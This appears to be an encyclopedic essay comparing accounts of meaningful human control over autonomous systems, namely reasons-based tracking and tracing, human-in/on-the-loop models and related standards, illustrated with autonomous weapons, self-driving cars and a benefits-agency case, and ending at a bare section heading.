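# Reasons-based human control compared with human-in-the-loop oversight, control theory and "appropriate human judgment"

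## Control, oversight and responsibility: the basic terms

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an autonomous system that, according to its advocates, prevents unacceptable risk and keeps people responsible for what the system does. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars and software. Its advocates disagree about what it consists of. Some define it by a person's place in the process, others by the power to hold a system within limits, the exercise of human judgment, or the reasons that the system's behaviour reflects.

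### Autonomy in a machine

In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government. Engineers and officials usually mean much less by it. They call a machine autonomous in a task if it carries out the task without further human input once someone has switched it on. Weapons are the standard example. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) uses the term "autonomous weapons systems" for systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous, however advanced it is, if its operator makes all of those decisions. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain any artificial intelligence.

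Governments have defined "autonomous" in different ways. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* compares a British definition with an American one. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". No existing or foreseeable weapon can do that, so on this definition the ethical debate concerns machines that may never exist. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Many existing weapons meet this definition, including Israel's Iron Dome defence system, the Harpy NG, a munition that can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy, and arguably even landmines.

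Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer the American definition as a starting point, but they treat it only as a necessary condition. It groups Iron Dome, whose autonomy has drawn little protest, with the Harpy, which may still be searching for targets when civilians come into view. Their view seems right, and it also applies to civilian machines. Knowing that a system is autonomous means knowing which steps it performs alone, but leaves open whether anyone controls it.

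### Causing, controlling and overseeing

A person can cause an outcome without controlling it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm leaves the technician able to see very little, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, because the technician lacked control. Matthias argues that a responsible person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely and choose from a suitable set of alternatives in light of those facts. The technician could send steering commands but did not meet most of these conditions.

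Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw a similar distinction in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Someone can be present and able to affect part of a process but have no influence over the parts that matter more morally. They may also have too little information or too few options to affect it usefully; the stock example is an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Even a large and intentional contribution may fall short of control if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or has no realistic idea of what the machine can do. The same distinction appears in law. Some forms of liability for damages require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An operator may therefore owe compensation for a harm without being guilty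 of a crime.

Oversight is the activity of setting limits for a system, monitoring it, correcting it and reviewing its results, whereas control is a power or a relation that a person has to the system. People can oversee a system conscientiously and still lack control of it. Matthias names two ways in which supervision fails. The machine may have better information than the supervisor, as a radar-based flight control system does, or it may handle too many variables too fast for anyone to follow, as the software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building does. A person can also have control without oversight, at least in simple cases. Someone who sets a mechanical timer controls when the lamp goes off and does not have to watch it.

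### The responsibility gap

Control matters largely because of its link to blame. Matthias observes that people ordinarily hold the operator responsible for what happens when a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible when it has a flaw. The operating manual sets the boundary between the two, because it describes what the device will do and so transfers control to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

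This rule breaks down for machines that learn. The Mars vehicle could instead store pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and choose its own route by comparing new ground with old. If it fell into a hole again, no command from the operator would have led it there. The programmer could reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the fatal choice rested on data the vehicle gathered after it reached Mars. Similarly, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing the executive to miss a meeting and a good deal of money to be lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters in use.

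The examples rest on an argument about how programming has changed. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect every instruction, find an error and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. A system that uses reinforcement learning, which means improving by trial and error, can also keep learning while in use. It has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must allow them. Part of the control the programmer once had passes to the environment in which the machine operates.

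Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. This creates a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

The argument is strong for single outputs but weaker for the decisions around them. Matthias grants in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it matters, because a company can be responsible for putting a product on the market even if it is not responsible for one half-hour wait. Also, not every harm without a culprit is a crisis. When the first Mars vehicle is lost, society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents that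 are nobody's fault. The gap is more troubling because learning machines would make such cases a regular part of life instead of rare misfortunes.

One remedy is to have a person check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias considers this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He rejects it because the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if an expert could accompany every machine, nobody would need the machine. That answer fits a remote clinic, but it fits much less well where an organisation has qualified staff and buys a machine to get through more cases than they could handle without it. Those staff can check the outputs, but the question remains whether checking gives them control.

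Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Matthias, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical work on control and responsibility, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. They hold that designers can and should combine high levels of machine autonomy with human control and responsibility. Most of the dispute about meaningful human control is over what this combination would require.

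### From the weapons debate to cars and software

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But two years earlier, a doctrine note from his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor. The note called it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data. According to the note, this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and followed the rules of engagement.

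Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise of human control, left unexplained, excluded very little, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, and the weapon's effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Because control must cover individual attacks, a weapon that goes from one attack to the next, when each calls for fresh thought about target and context, does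 not meet the standard, even if a person launched it.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) set out its reasoning more fully, deriving the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. Some control is therefore necessary, and it has to pass a threshold. The word "meaningful" refers to that threshold but does not specify where it lies. Article 36 acknowledged this and pointed out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need just as much further definition.

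The phrase's openness helped it spread. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, records that many states welcomed the idea at a meeting of experts in May 2014, while others wanted it worked out further. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit part of the phrase's success to "constructive ambiguity". States that could not agree on which weapons are autonomous could still discuss how much control people should keep over weapons in general. Parties to the treaty later endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, but they agreed on little beyond that.

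It has moved only a little since. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's Seventh Review Conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. The article also notes that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Much therefore still depends on what "meaningfully" means.

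Meanwhile, the phrase "meaningful human control" came to be used outside warfare. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars, citing a driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, misidentified a large white truck as part of the sky. Davidovic (2023) reports that many scholars demand meaningful human control over powerful algorithms. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) proposed properties that developers of AI systems could act on in *Meaningful human control*, and Calvert (2025) was still working on how to put the idea into practice in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

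Wider use has made the ambiguity worse. In 2014, UNIDIR was already asking what the control was supposed to be over, since people who dropped "individual attacks" from the phrase might mean the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Each word in "meaningful human control" is similarly ambiguous. "Meaningful" normally describes the control, but it can also mean that the human must have particular skills. A passer-by, for example, cannot control a program that reads X-rays. It can even describe the object of control, if the worry is that people will lose their say over what is meaningful in life. "Human" might refer to the designer who chooses the training data, the operator, the person about whom the system decides, or a government that permits or forbids its use. "Control" might apply to the data, the inputs, the outputs or the settings in which the system runs. Two people could therefore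 disagree about whether a program is under human control and both be right, because a government can have firm control over where the program operates while the operator has no idea why it produced a given result.

### Four answers to one question

Is this system under human control? Four conceptions of control supply four tests.

- On the reasons-based account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it is only if the system's behaviour tracks the relevant human moral reasons and its results trace back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own answerability for it.
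- On loop models, it is if a person has the right place in what Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, calls the "sensing–decision–action loop", for instance as someone who must approve an action or who can stop it.
- On the control-theoretic account, it is if someone can keep chosen variables within chosen limits despite disturbances.
- On the standard of appropriate human judgment, which comes from United States policy on autonomous weapons, it is if commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

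"Appropriate human judgment" refers to the use of force, but its central idea, that people should be able to exercise as much judgment as the situation calls for, also makes sense for other decisions.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a system that checks payments and flags 600 of them a day for suspension. No suspension takes effect until a caseworker approves it. The agency has one caseworker for the job, who has to get through all 600 flags in an eight-hour day. That leaves 48 seconds per case, without breaks.

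If 5% of the flags are wrong, then on a typical day 30 of the 600 concern people who are entitled to their money, and nothing distinguishes those 30 from the other 570. If the caseworker approves one of these wrong flags, someone goes without a payment they are due. The developers decided what the system looks for and the managers decided how many cases one person should handle, but the caseworker's name is on the approval.

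## The reasons-based account: tracking and tracing

The reasons-based account grew out of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how much control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. They defended a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if all their actions have prior causes. Libertarians about free will disagree, because they think responsibility depends on a special human power to act independently of such causes. Machines have no such power, so on the libertarian view people may not be responsible for any decision they hand to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore built on compatibilism. Compatibilists look at how a decision comes about, and that process can include machines.

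### Guidance control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to explain the relevant kind of control. The driver of the first car steers right but could have gone left. The second car has a hidden steering fault that would have made it go right whatever the driver tried. Its driver, unaware of the fault, wants to turn right and does so, and the fault plays no part in the turn. Fischer calls the power to steer the car somewhere else "regulative control" and the actual steering "guidance control". The second driver has only guidance control but seems just as responsible for the turn as the first driver.

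One might object that this driver could at least have tried to turn left. Fischer replies with a type of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced, in which a hidden intervener monitors someone's brain and would step in at the first inclination to choose differently. The person never has that inclination, so the intervener never acts. Fischer concludes that the person is responsible for the choice even though no real alternative was open. If he is right, responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the action, not on what else the person could have brought about.

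Fischer and Ravizza call this process a mechanism, meaning little more than the way the decision came about. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the agent's own.

To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed, imagine the person had a good reason to do something else, and ask whether they would recognise it and act on it. A strong standard would require the person to act on every such reason, but that would excuse anyone who knows better and gives in to temptation. A weak standard would require only one imaginable case in which the person acts on such a reason, so someone whose responses form no sensible pattern could pass. Fischer and Ravizza propose a standard between the two, moderate responsiveness, which requires the person to recognise reasons regularly, including moral ones, but to have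 only some capacity to act on them.

This requirement excludes behaviour caused by phobias and powerful drugs. Someone with agoraphobia might see a stranger in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. They recognise this as a strong reason to go outside, but the phobia keeps them from reacting to it, and they stay indoors. Potent drugs, addiction and some brain lesions also produce behaviour that would continue despite strong reasons to stop. In these cases the behaviour comes from the person, but they lack the kind of control over it that responsibility requires.

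Fischer acknowledges that many philosophers reject his lenient standard for reaction. Under this standard, someone with agoraphobia who would leave the house only if it were on fire might count as responsible for not helping the stranger, because they do react to one reason. Fischer says he could give up the standard without losing his main claims. Machines raise a similar difficulty, since somebody has to decide how much responsiveness is enough.

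Responsiveness to reasons is not enough, because a hypnotist or brainwasher could give someone a mechanism that responds to reasons very well. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which excludes these cases as well as subliminal persuasion and indoctrination. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on the basis of their evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react morally to them for those effects. A coin, like a computer, is a device outside the person's head, but someone who decides an important matter by tossing one has knowingly adopted a random procedure and cannot blame the coin for the result.

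### Tracking: from knowing a fact to responding to a reason

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their "system" therefore includes the human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions, as well as the software. Such a system is responsive to reasons only if its behaviour varies with people's moral reasons for and against what it does.

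To make this idea precise, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but some justified beliefs seem to be true by luck. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final between the same players, which Federer won. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that Federer is the champion is justified and true, but it is not knowledge.

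Nozick held that a person knows a proposition P only if four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes that P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, the person would believe that P.

The viewer fails the third condition, because the old footage would have produced the same belief if Federer had lost. The "if" in this condition has to be subjunctive, meaning that it concerns what the viewer would have believed in a situation where Federer lost. Logicians also use a simpler "if", the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. The viewer would pass trivially on that reading, because Federer did not lose.

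A belief that meets these conditions tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. A method of finding things out can also track the truth. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence when it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for fallible systems that work with probabilities, and accept that people may have to set a threshold of reliability for a given purpose.

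A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant difference, as their example of huskies and wolves illustrates. An algorithm learns from labelled photographs to tell the two animals apart, and it sorts new photographs correctly. But most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the algorithm has learned to detect snow. Its successes so far depend on the photographs having the usual backgrounds, and it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to tell them apart across a wide variety of settings, including a husky in snow and a wolf on grass.

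Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a medical version of this problem. A neural network might sort images into "cancer" and "not cancer" using non-medical information accidentally left in them. It can score well on a test set that contains the same information, and its users may find it hard to anticipate the error because they cannot easily tell what the network relies on.

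Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to act on those reasons. A weapon that detected children perfectly and fired anyway would track the facts but not the reasons. A weapon whose rules told it to spare children would still fail to act on the right reasons if its camera mistook them for adults. The reasons can also depend on the facts. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's moral reasons may change, and the system's behaviour has to change with them.

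The first necessary condition, tracking, follows from this. To be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The condition applies no matter how many models, devices and layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

The words "demonstrably and verifiably" make the condition considerably stricter. A system that responds to the right reasons still fails if nobody can show that it does. In Ratti's version for scientific tools, the tracking condition does not hold if scientists cannot establish that a tool meets their standards. This is hard to establish for neural networks, whose workings people can examine only indirectly. The demand is still reasonable, because the users of the husky classifier would have had no reason to worry if they had asked only whether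 it had been right so far.

The tracking condition does not require a system to have a general capacity for moral understanding. A car can respond to the reasons for stopping at a crossing without understanding why a pedestrian's life matters. People can also help a system meet this condition by simplifying its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if it drove in a separate lane where it never met them.

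How responsive a system needs to be depends on its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more to a user's distress than a similar robot in a shop. They are less clear about whether control itself comes in degrees. Ratti notes this uncertainty and, for science, treats control as a continuum that increases as the conditions are more fully met. A continuum would suit real systems, which respond to some reasons and miss others, but an authority deciding whether to permit a system would still need a cut-off.

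The condition also does not specify whose reasons count, only that they must be human. A system may ignore the operator's reasons in some circumstances if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities. The car should perhaps also follow some unwritten conventions of the road, but it need not adopt one driver's eccentric reading of the rules. People who agree on the definition can therefore disagree about whether a particular car satisfies it if they disagree about which norms the car should follow.

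### Tracing: finding a person who understands

A system could respond well to moral reasons without anyone understanding what it does or accepting that they must answer for it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, such a system would be like a person who behaves sensibly under hypnosis. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, tracing, is meant to rule this out.

Tracing is a familiar idea in the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be too impaired by then to meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility. But while still sober, the driver chose to drink, knowing that they would drive afterward and that this might cause an accident. Their responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea instead, responsibility would trace back to that person, and the driver would be innocent.

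This reasoning can extend to cases where one person sets up another's choice. In one thought experiment, a captain is about to shoot a group of prisoners and tells a visitor, Jim, to select one of them to die. If Jim refuses, the captain will have them all shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the threat traces back to the captain, because he left Jim with only terrible options.

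Many people may have shaped the situation in which a complex machine acts. Aircraft have collision avoidance systems that can steer them away from each other, and pilots normally defer to these systems when there are only seconds to act. A pilot can override the system, for example when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Suppose a pilot could have checked before take-off whether the cockpit would allow an override, but didn't. If the system then prevents the pilot from avoiding a crash, the pilot may be responsible because of that earlier failure.

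But no pilot can check everything alone, so pilots have to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did a poor job, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

The tracing condition then requires that the system's actions be traceable to a "proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. This person must satisfy two sub-conditions:

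- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them, given the system's effects on the world and the role they occupy.

The same person must satisfy both, so it is not enough if a programmer meets (a) and a commander meets (b).

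The phrase "in a position to understand" is the weak point of this formulation. Fischer's idea of ownership requires people to actually hold the relevant beliefs about themselves, but tracing, read literally, might be satisfied by someone who has the manual and never opens it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more. They doubt that military commanders can properly assess an autonomous weapon just because official procedures tell them to, and they say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. It would be better to read the sub-conditions in this demanding way, because otherwise an organisation could satisfy tracing by handing someone a document.

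The demanding reading also explains why tracing belongs in an account of control, and not only in an account of liability after an accident. A person who knows how a system could go wrong, and that they will have to answer for it, has both the information and the motive to prevent the harm.

### What the two conditions leave open

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under their definition, a system that fails either condition lacks such control, but meeting both does not guarantee it. Someone could accept the account and add a further requirement, such as a working off switch.

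A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad, since the reasons it tracks may be those of people with bad goals. An unlawful attack, for example, can be under control if a commander knowingly uses the weapon to carry it out. Similarly, a burglar who plans a theft carefully has plenty of control over it, and that is part of why the burglar is to blame.

The person in control also does not have to be near the action in space or time. The drunk driver's decisive choice came before the journey. An engineer who finished work on a system a year ago might satisfy the tracing condition today, and the system might track the reasons of legislators who have never seen it. On this account, moving a human closer to the action improves control only if it makes the system more responsive to reasons or adds to someone's understanding.

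### A missed appointment

Suppose the benefits system from the earlier example flags people who miss a compulsory appointment, and the law excuses anyone with a good reason. One claimant missed the appointment because she was in hospital, and another forgot. Would the system treat them differently?

If the agency's database records only whether people attended, the system cannot distinguish the two claimants and flags both. It flags the woman whether she was in hospital or at home watching television. Because the system does not track this relevant fact, it cannot act on the reason that depends on it.

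Adding hospital stays to the agency's database would achieve nothing if the formula that selects cases gave them no weight, because the system would have the fact but not respond to the reason. If the formula did use them, the system would pass the test for hospital stays, but it might still fail for a parent whose child fell ill that morning or for someone whose letter went to an old address. Tracking requires the right response across a good range of such cases, and an agency that fixes them one at a time may not know how many remain.

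The overall error rate doesn't show what the system is responding to either. In the example, 95% of the flags are correct. That could be because the system responds to the grounds on which people lose their entitlement, or because missed appointments happen to correlate with those grounds, as snow did with wolves. In the second case, the system will systematically misjudge people with good excuses, just as huskies in snow are mistaken for wolves.

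The caseworker is also part of the system. A caseworker who phoned each claimant before approving a suspension would find out about the hospital stay, and the process as a whole would respond to it even though the software does not. But caseworkers have 48 seconds per case and a screen that shows only a missed appointment, so this will almost never happen. The process therefore fails to track the excuse even with the caseworker included.

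To apply tracing, we ask who understands that a good excuse would make no difference. The caseworker may assume that the software has already removed such cases. A director who has studied the design and approved the workload might know better. If the director also realises that claimants could rightly hold them to account, the director satisfies both sub-conditions. Tracing is then met, but tracking still fails, so the system is not under meaningful human control. The director can at least be expected to repair it, by having the database changed or hiring more caseworkers. If nobody in the agency has this understanding, the wrong suspensions will continue, and everyone may think that somebody else is dealing with excuses.

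The verdict on tracking depends on the assumption that the law excuses people with good reasons. If legislators had instead considered hospital stays and decided to suspend payments anyway, a system that ignored the woman's excuse would do exactly what they wanted. It would track the legislators' reasons but not the reasons a fair-minded person would see in her situation. We need to know what kind of reasons the system is supposed to track before we can say whether it is under control.

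### Reasons that move people and reasons that are good

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, and many philosophers take it to be a mental state, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. Someone who takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but if the sky stays clear, they had no normative reason. Even someone who is right about the weather can be mistaken about what it gives them reason to do.

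Much of the work that followed the 2018 paper blurred this distinction. It counted intentions, plans, values and norms as reasons, and sorted them from proximal ones, such as an intention to brake now, to distal ones, such as a plan to get home safely. The philosopher Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. He uses the example of addiction, one of the cases that guidance control was meant to exclude. People with an addiction have motivating reasons for taking a drug, since they want the high and believe the drug will provide it. If control were responsiveness to motivating reasons, they would be in full control. We think they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. Meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility from the guidance-control theory of responsibility, so it should concern the same kind of reasons.

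The argument is convincing, and it matters for design. A benefits manager may believe that nearly everyone who misses an appointment is cheating. A system built around this belief would follow the manager's motivating reasons and suspend payments to people who missed appointments because they were in hospital. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the system fails the tracking condition, because being in hospital is a reason against suspension whatever the manager believes.

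However, the normative reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system under control may serve bad ends. If only good reasons count, a weapon that does what a murderous commander wants is not tracking the relevant reasons, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it is. Their paper supports both readings. They accept a wrongdoer's aims as reasons to track, but they also say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow. A defender of the account will probably have to accept either that a system that reliably serves an evil purpose is outside meaningful human control, or that control over such a system consists of responsiveness to motivating reasons.

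### Whose reasons are they?

Veluwenkamp sees a further problem. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, meaning they refer to the person who has them. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, that is a reason for me but not for a stranger. Other reasons are agent-neutral. If I should visit her because it would make her happy, anyone who could make her equally happy has the same reason. Classical utilitarians, who believe that everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

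This is a problem if tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible. Some advocates of the account have suggested that the people in control of a system are the ones whose reasons it tracks. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, the designer has the same reasons as the operator, and it makes no sense to ask whose reasons the system tracks. The claimant's hospital stay, for example, would be a reason against suspension for the caseworker, the director, the developers and everyone else. Appealing to motivating reasons avoids the problem, because each person's beliefs and desires are their own. But an account based on motivating reasons would lose the support of the theory of responsibility that made it attractive.

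Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Advocates could deny that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many versions of consequentialism. They could choose motivating reasons and justify the account on other grounds. Or, as he prefers, they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose. This would change the original account little, because the 2018 definition of tracking mentions the relevant human moral reasons without saying that they must belong to the person who answers for the system, whereas tracing explicitly requires such a person.

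Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that tracking concerns normative reasons but think it can still help to assign responsibility. They argue that people's roles tie reasons to them, including when AI agents carry out long series of actions on their behalf. Their main example is the head of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. She should keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution and make time for certain students as their supervisor. Following the philosopher Michael Hardimon, they hold that such obligations come with a social position and are not simply a matter of personal choice. Even if everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, this reason enters the agent's instructions through her role, so an agent that responds to it is tracking her reasons in particular.

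Baum and colleagues admit that this reply limits the account to cases where somebody occupies a role that gives them the reasons in question and the system acts on that person's behalf. The head of the research group fits this description well, but nobody does in the case of a program that someone released years ago and that now runs without any person or organisation in charge.

Even in the favourable case, the reply would not satisfy a committed utilitarian, for whom a role only shows who is best placed to act on a reason that everyone shares. The reply therefore assumes that roles can give people reasons of their own, which is close to the first of Veluwenkamp's three options. Many people will accept this assumption easily, since they already believe that doctors owe their patients something that passers-by do not.

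In the benefits agency, the developers should build a system that can take account of excuses, the director should provide enough staff to check them, and the caseworker should not approve a suspension that looks wrong. Baum and colleagues expect such duties to overlap, and they regard the resulting abundance of responsible people as more manageable than a responsibility gap. Roles make it easier to say who should have done what, but they can give someone a duty without the means to fulfil it. The caseworker, for example, should protect claimants who are entitled to their money, but the caseworker's screen does not show the hospital stay.

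## Loop models: a human in, on or off the loop

In the benefits agency, no suspension takes effect until the caseworker approves it. On a loop model, this fact largely settles whether a human controls the process. The vocabulary of loops comes from engineers who were studying how people work with automatic machines, not trying to explain moral responsibility.

### From undersea robots to weapons

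In engineering, a loop is a cycle of measuring and responding. Someone who keeps the water in a tank at a set level by watching a gauge and turning a valve is in the loop. According to *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, computers began to take over such tasks in the late 1950s, and the operator moved to monitoring. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied this arrangement under the name "supervisory control". The computer runs an inner loop with the machine, while the person runs an outer loop with the computer, giving it occasional instructions and watching the results.

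Researchers at MIT built a mechanical arm in the late 1970s that worked this way. To teach it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position, and programmed it to grip, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met strong resistance, which meant the nut was still on the bolt, it let go and started again. The operator did not direct each turn but could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

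Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed six things a supervisor does: plan the task, teach it to the computer, monitor the work, discover when the computer fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. His later list has five: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine is working, and most later discussion of humans and loops concerns these two. They can leave operators with what the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes as "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

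In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how the task of operating an underwater vehicle remotely changes with the degree of automation. They introduced a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without having to tell anyone. In the version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.

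Writers on weapons mostly use three positions instead of ten levels. A human in the loop must authorise each attack. A human on the loop supervises, and can stop, a weapon that attacks by itself. If the human is off the loop, or "out of the loop", the weapon attacks with no human input or supervision at the time. Even the first position is vague. ICIP's *losing control of our humanity* points out that it could mean merely pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for a mission.

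Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the present use of "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm; in weapons, to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, to provide responses from which the model learns. Someone who labels photographs to train a model is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but may have no say over what the finished model does.

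### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted the engineers' research to weapons. In his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he distinguishes five levels of human control and gives a verdict on each. The last column of the table adds the corresponding loop position.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Position |
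|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | In the loop |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | In the loop |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable | In the loop |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | On the loop |
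| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | Off the loop |

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3, although the human is in the loop at both, because of how people think. They think quickly and automatically about routine tasks, and more slowly and deliberately about difficult decisions. When thinking automatically, they suppress doubt, favour whatever a computer suggests, and ignore evidence that is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a fighter until someone looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. At level 3 the program offers a single answer, and the human is likely to accept it without looking around. Sharkey cites an experiment with a missile-planning interface in which operators at this level did significantly worse when the computer was wrong.

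At level 4 the human also has to hurry, and the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. Sharkey thinks this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. His verdicts therefore depend mainly on whether a person has the time and attention to deliberate, and whether that person is in, on or off the loop is only a rough guide to that.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt the scale with a small change. At their fourth level, a supervisor can still override the weapon's choices and abort the attack, but they do not define this power by a short veto period. They also want to use the scale differently, with rules that set the required level according to factors such as where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task, rather than accepting or rejecting a level for every weapon. Such rules could require more control over a munition that roams for hours than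 over a fixed missile defence.

### Gates and switches

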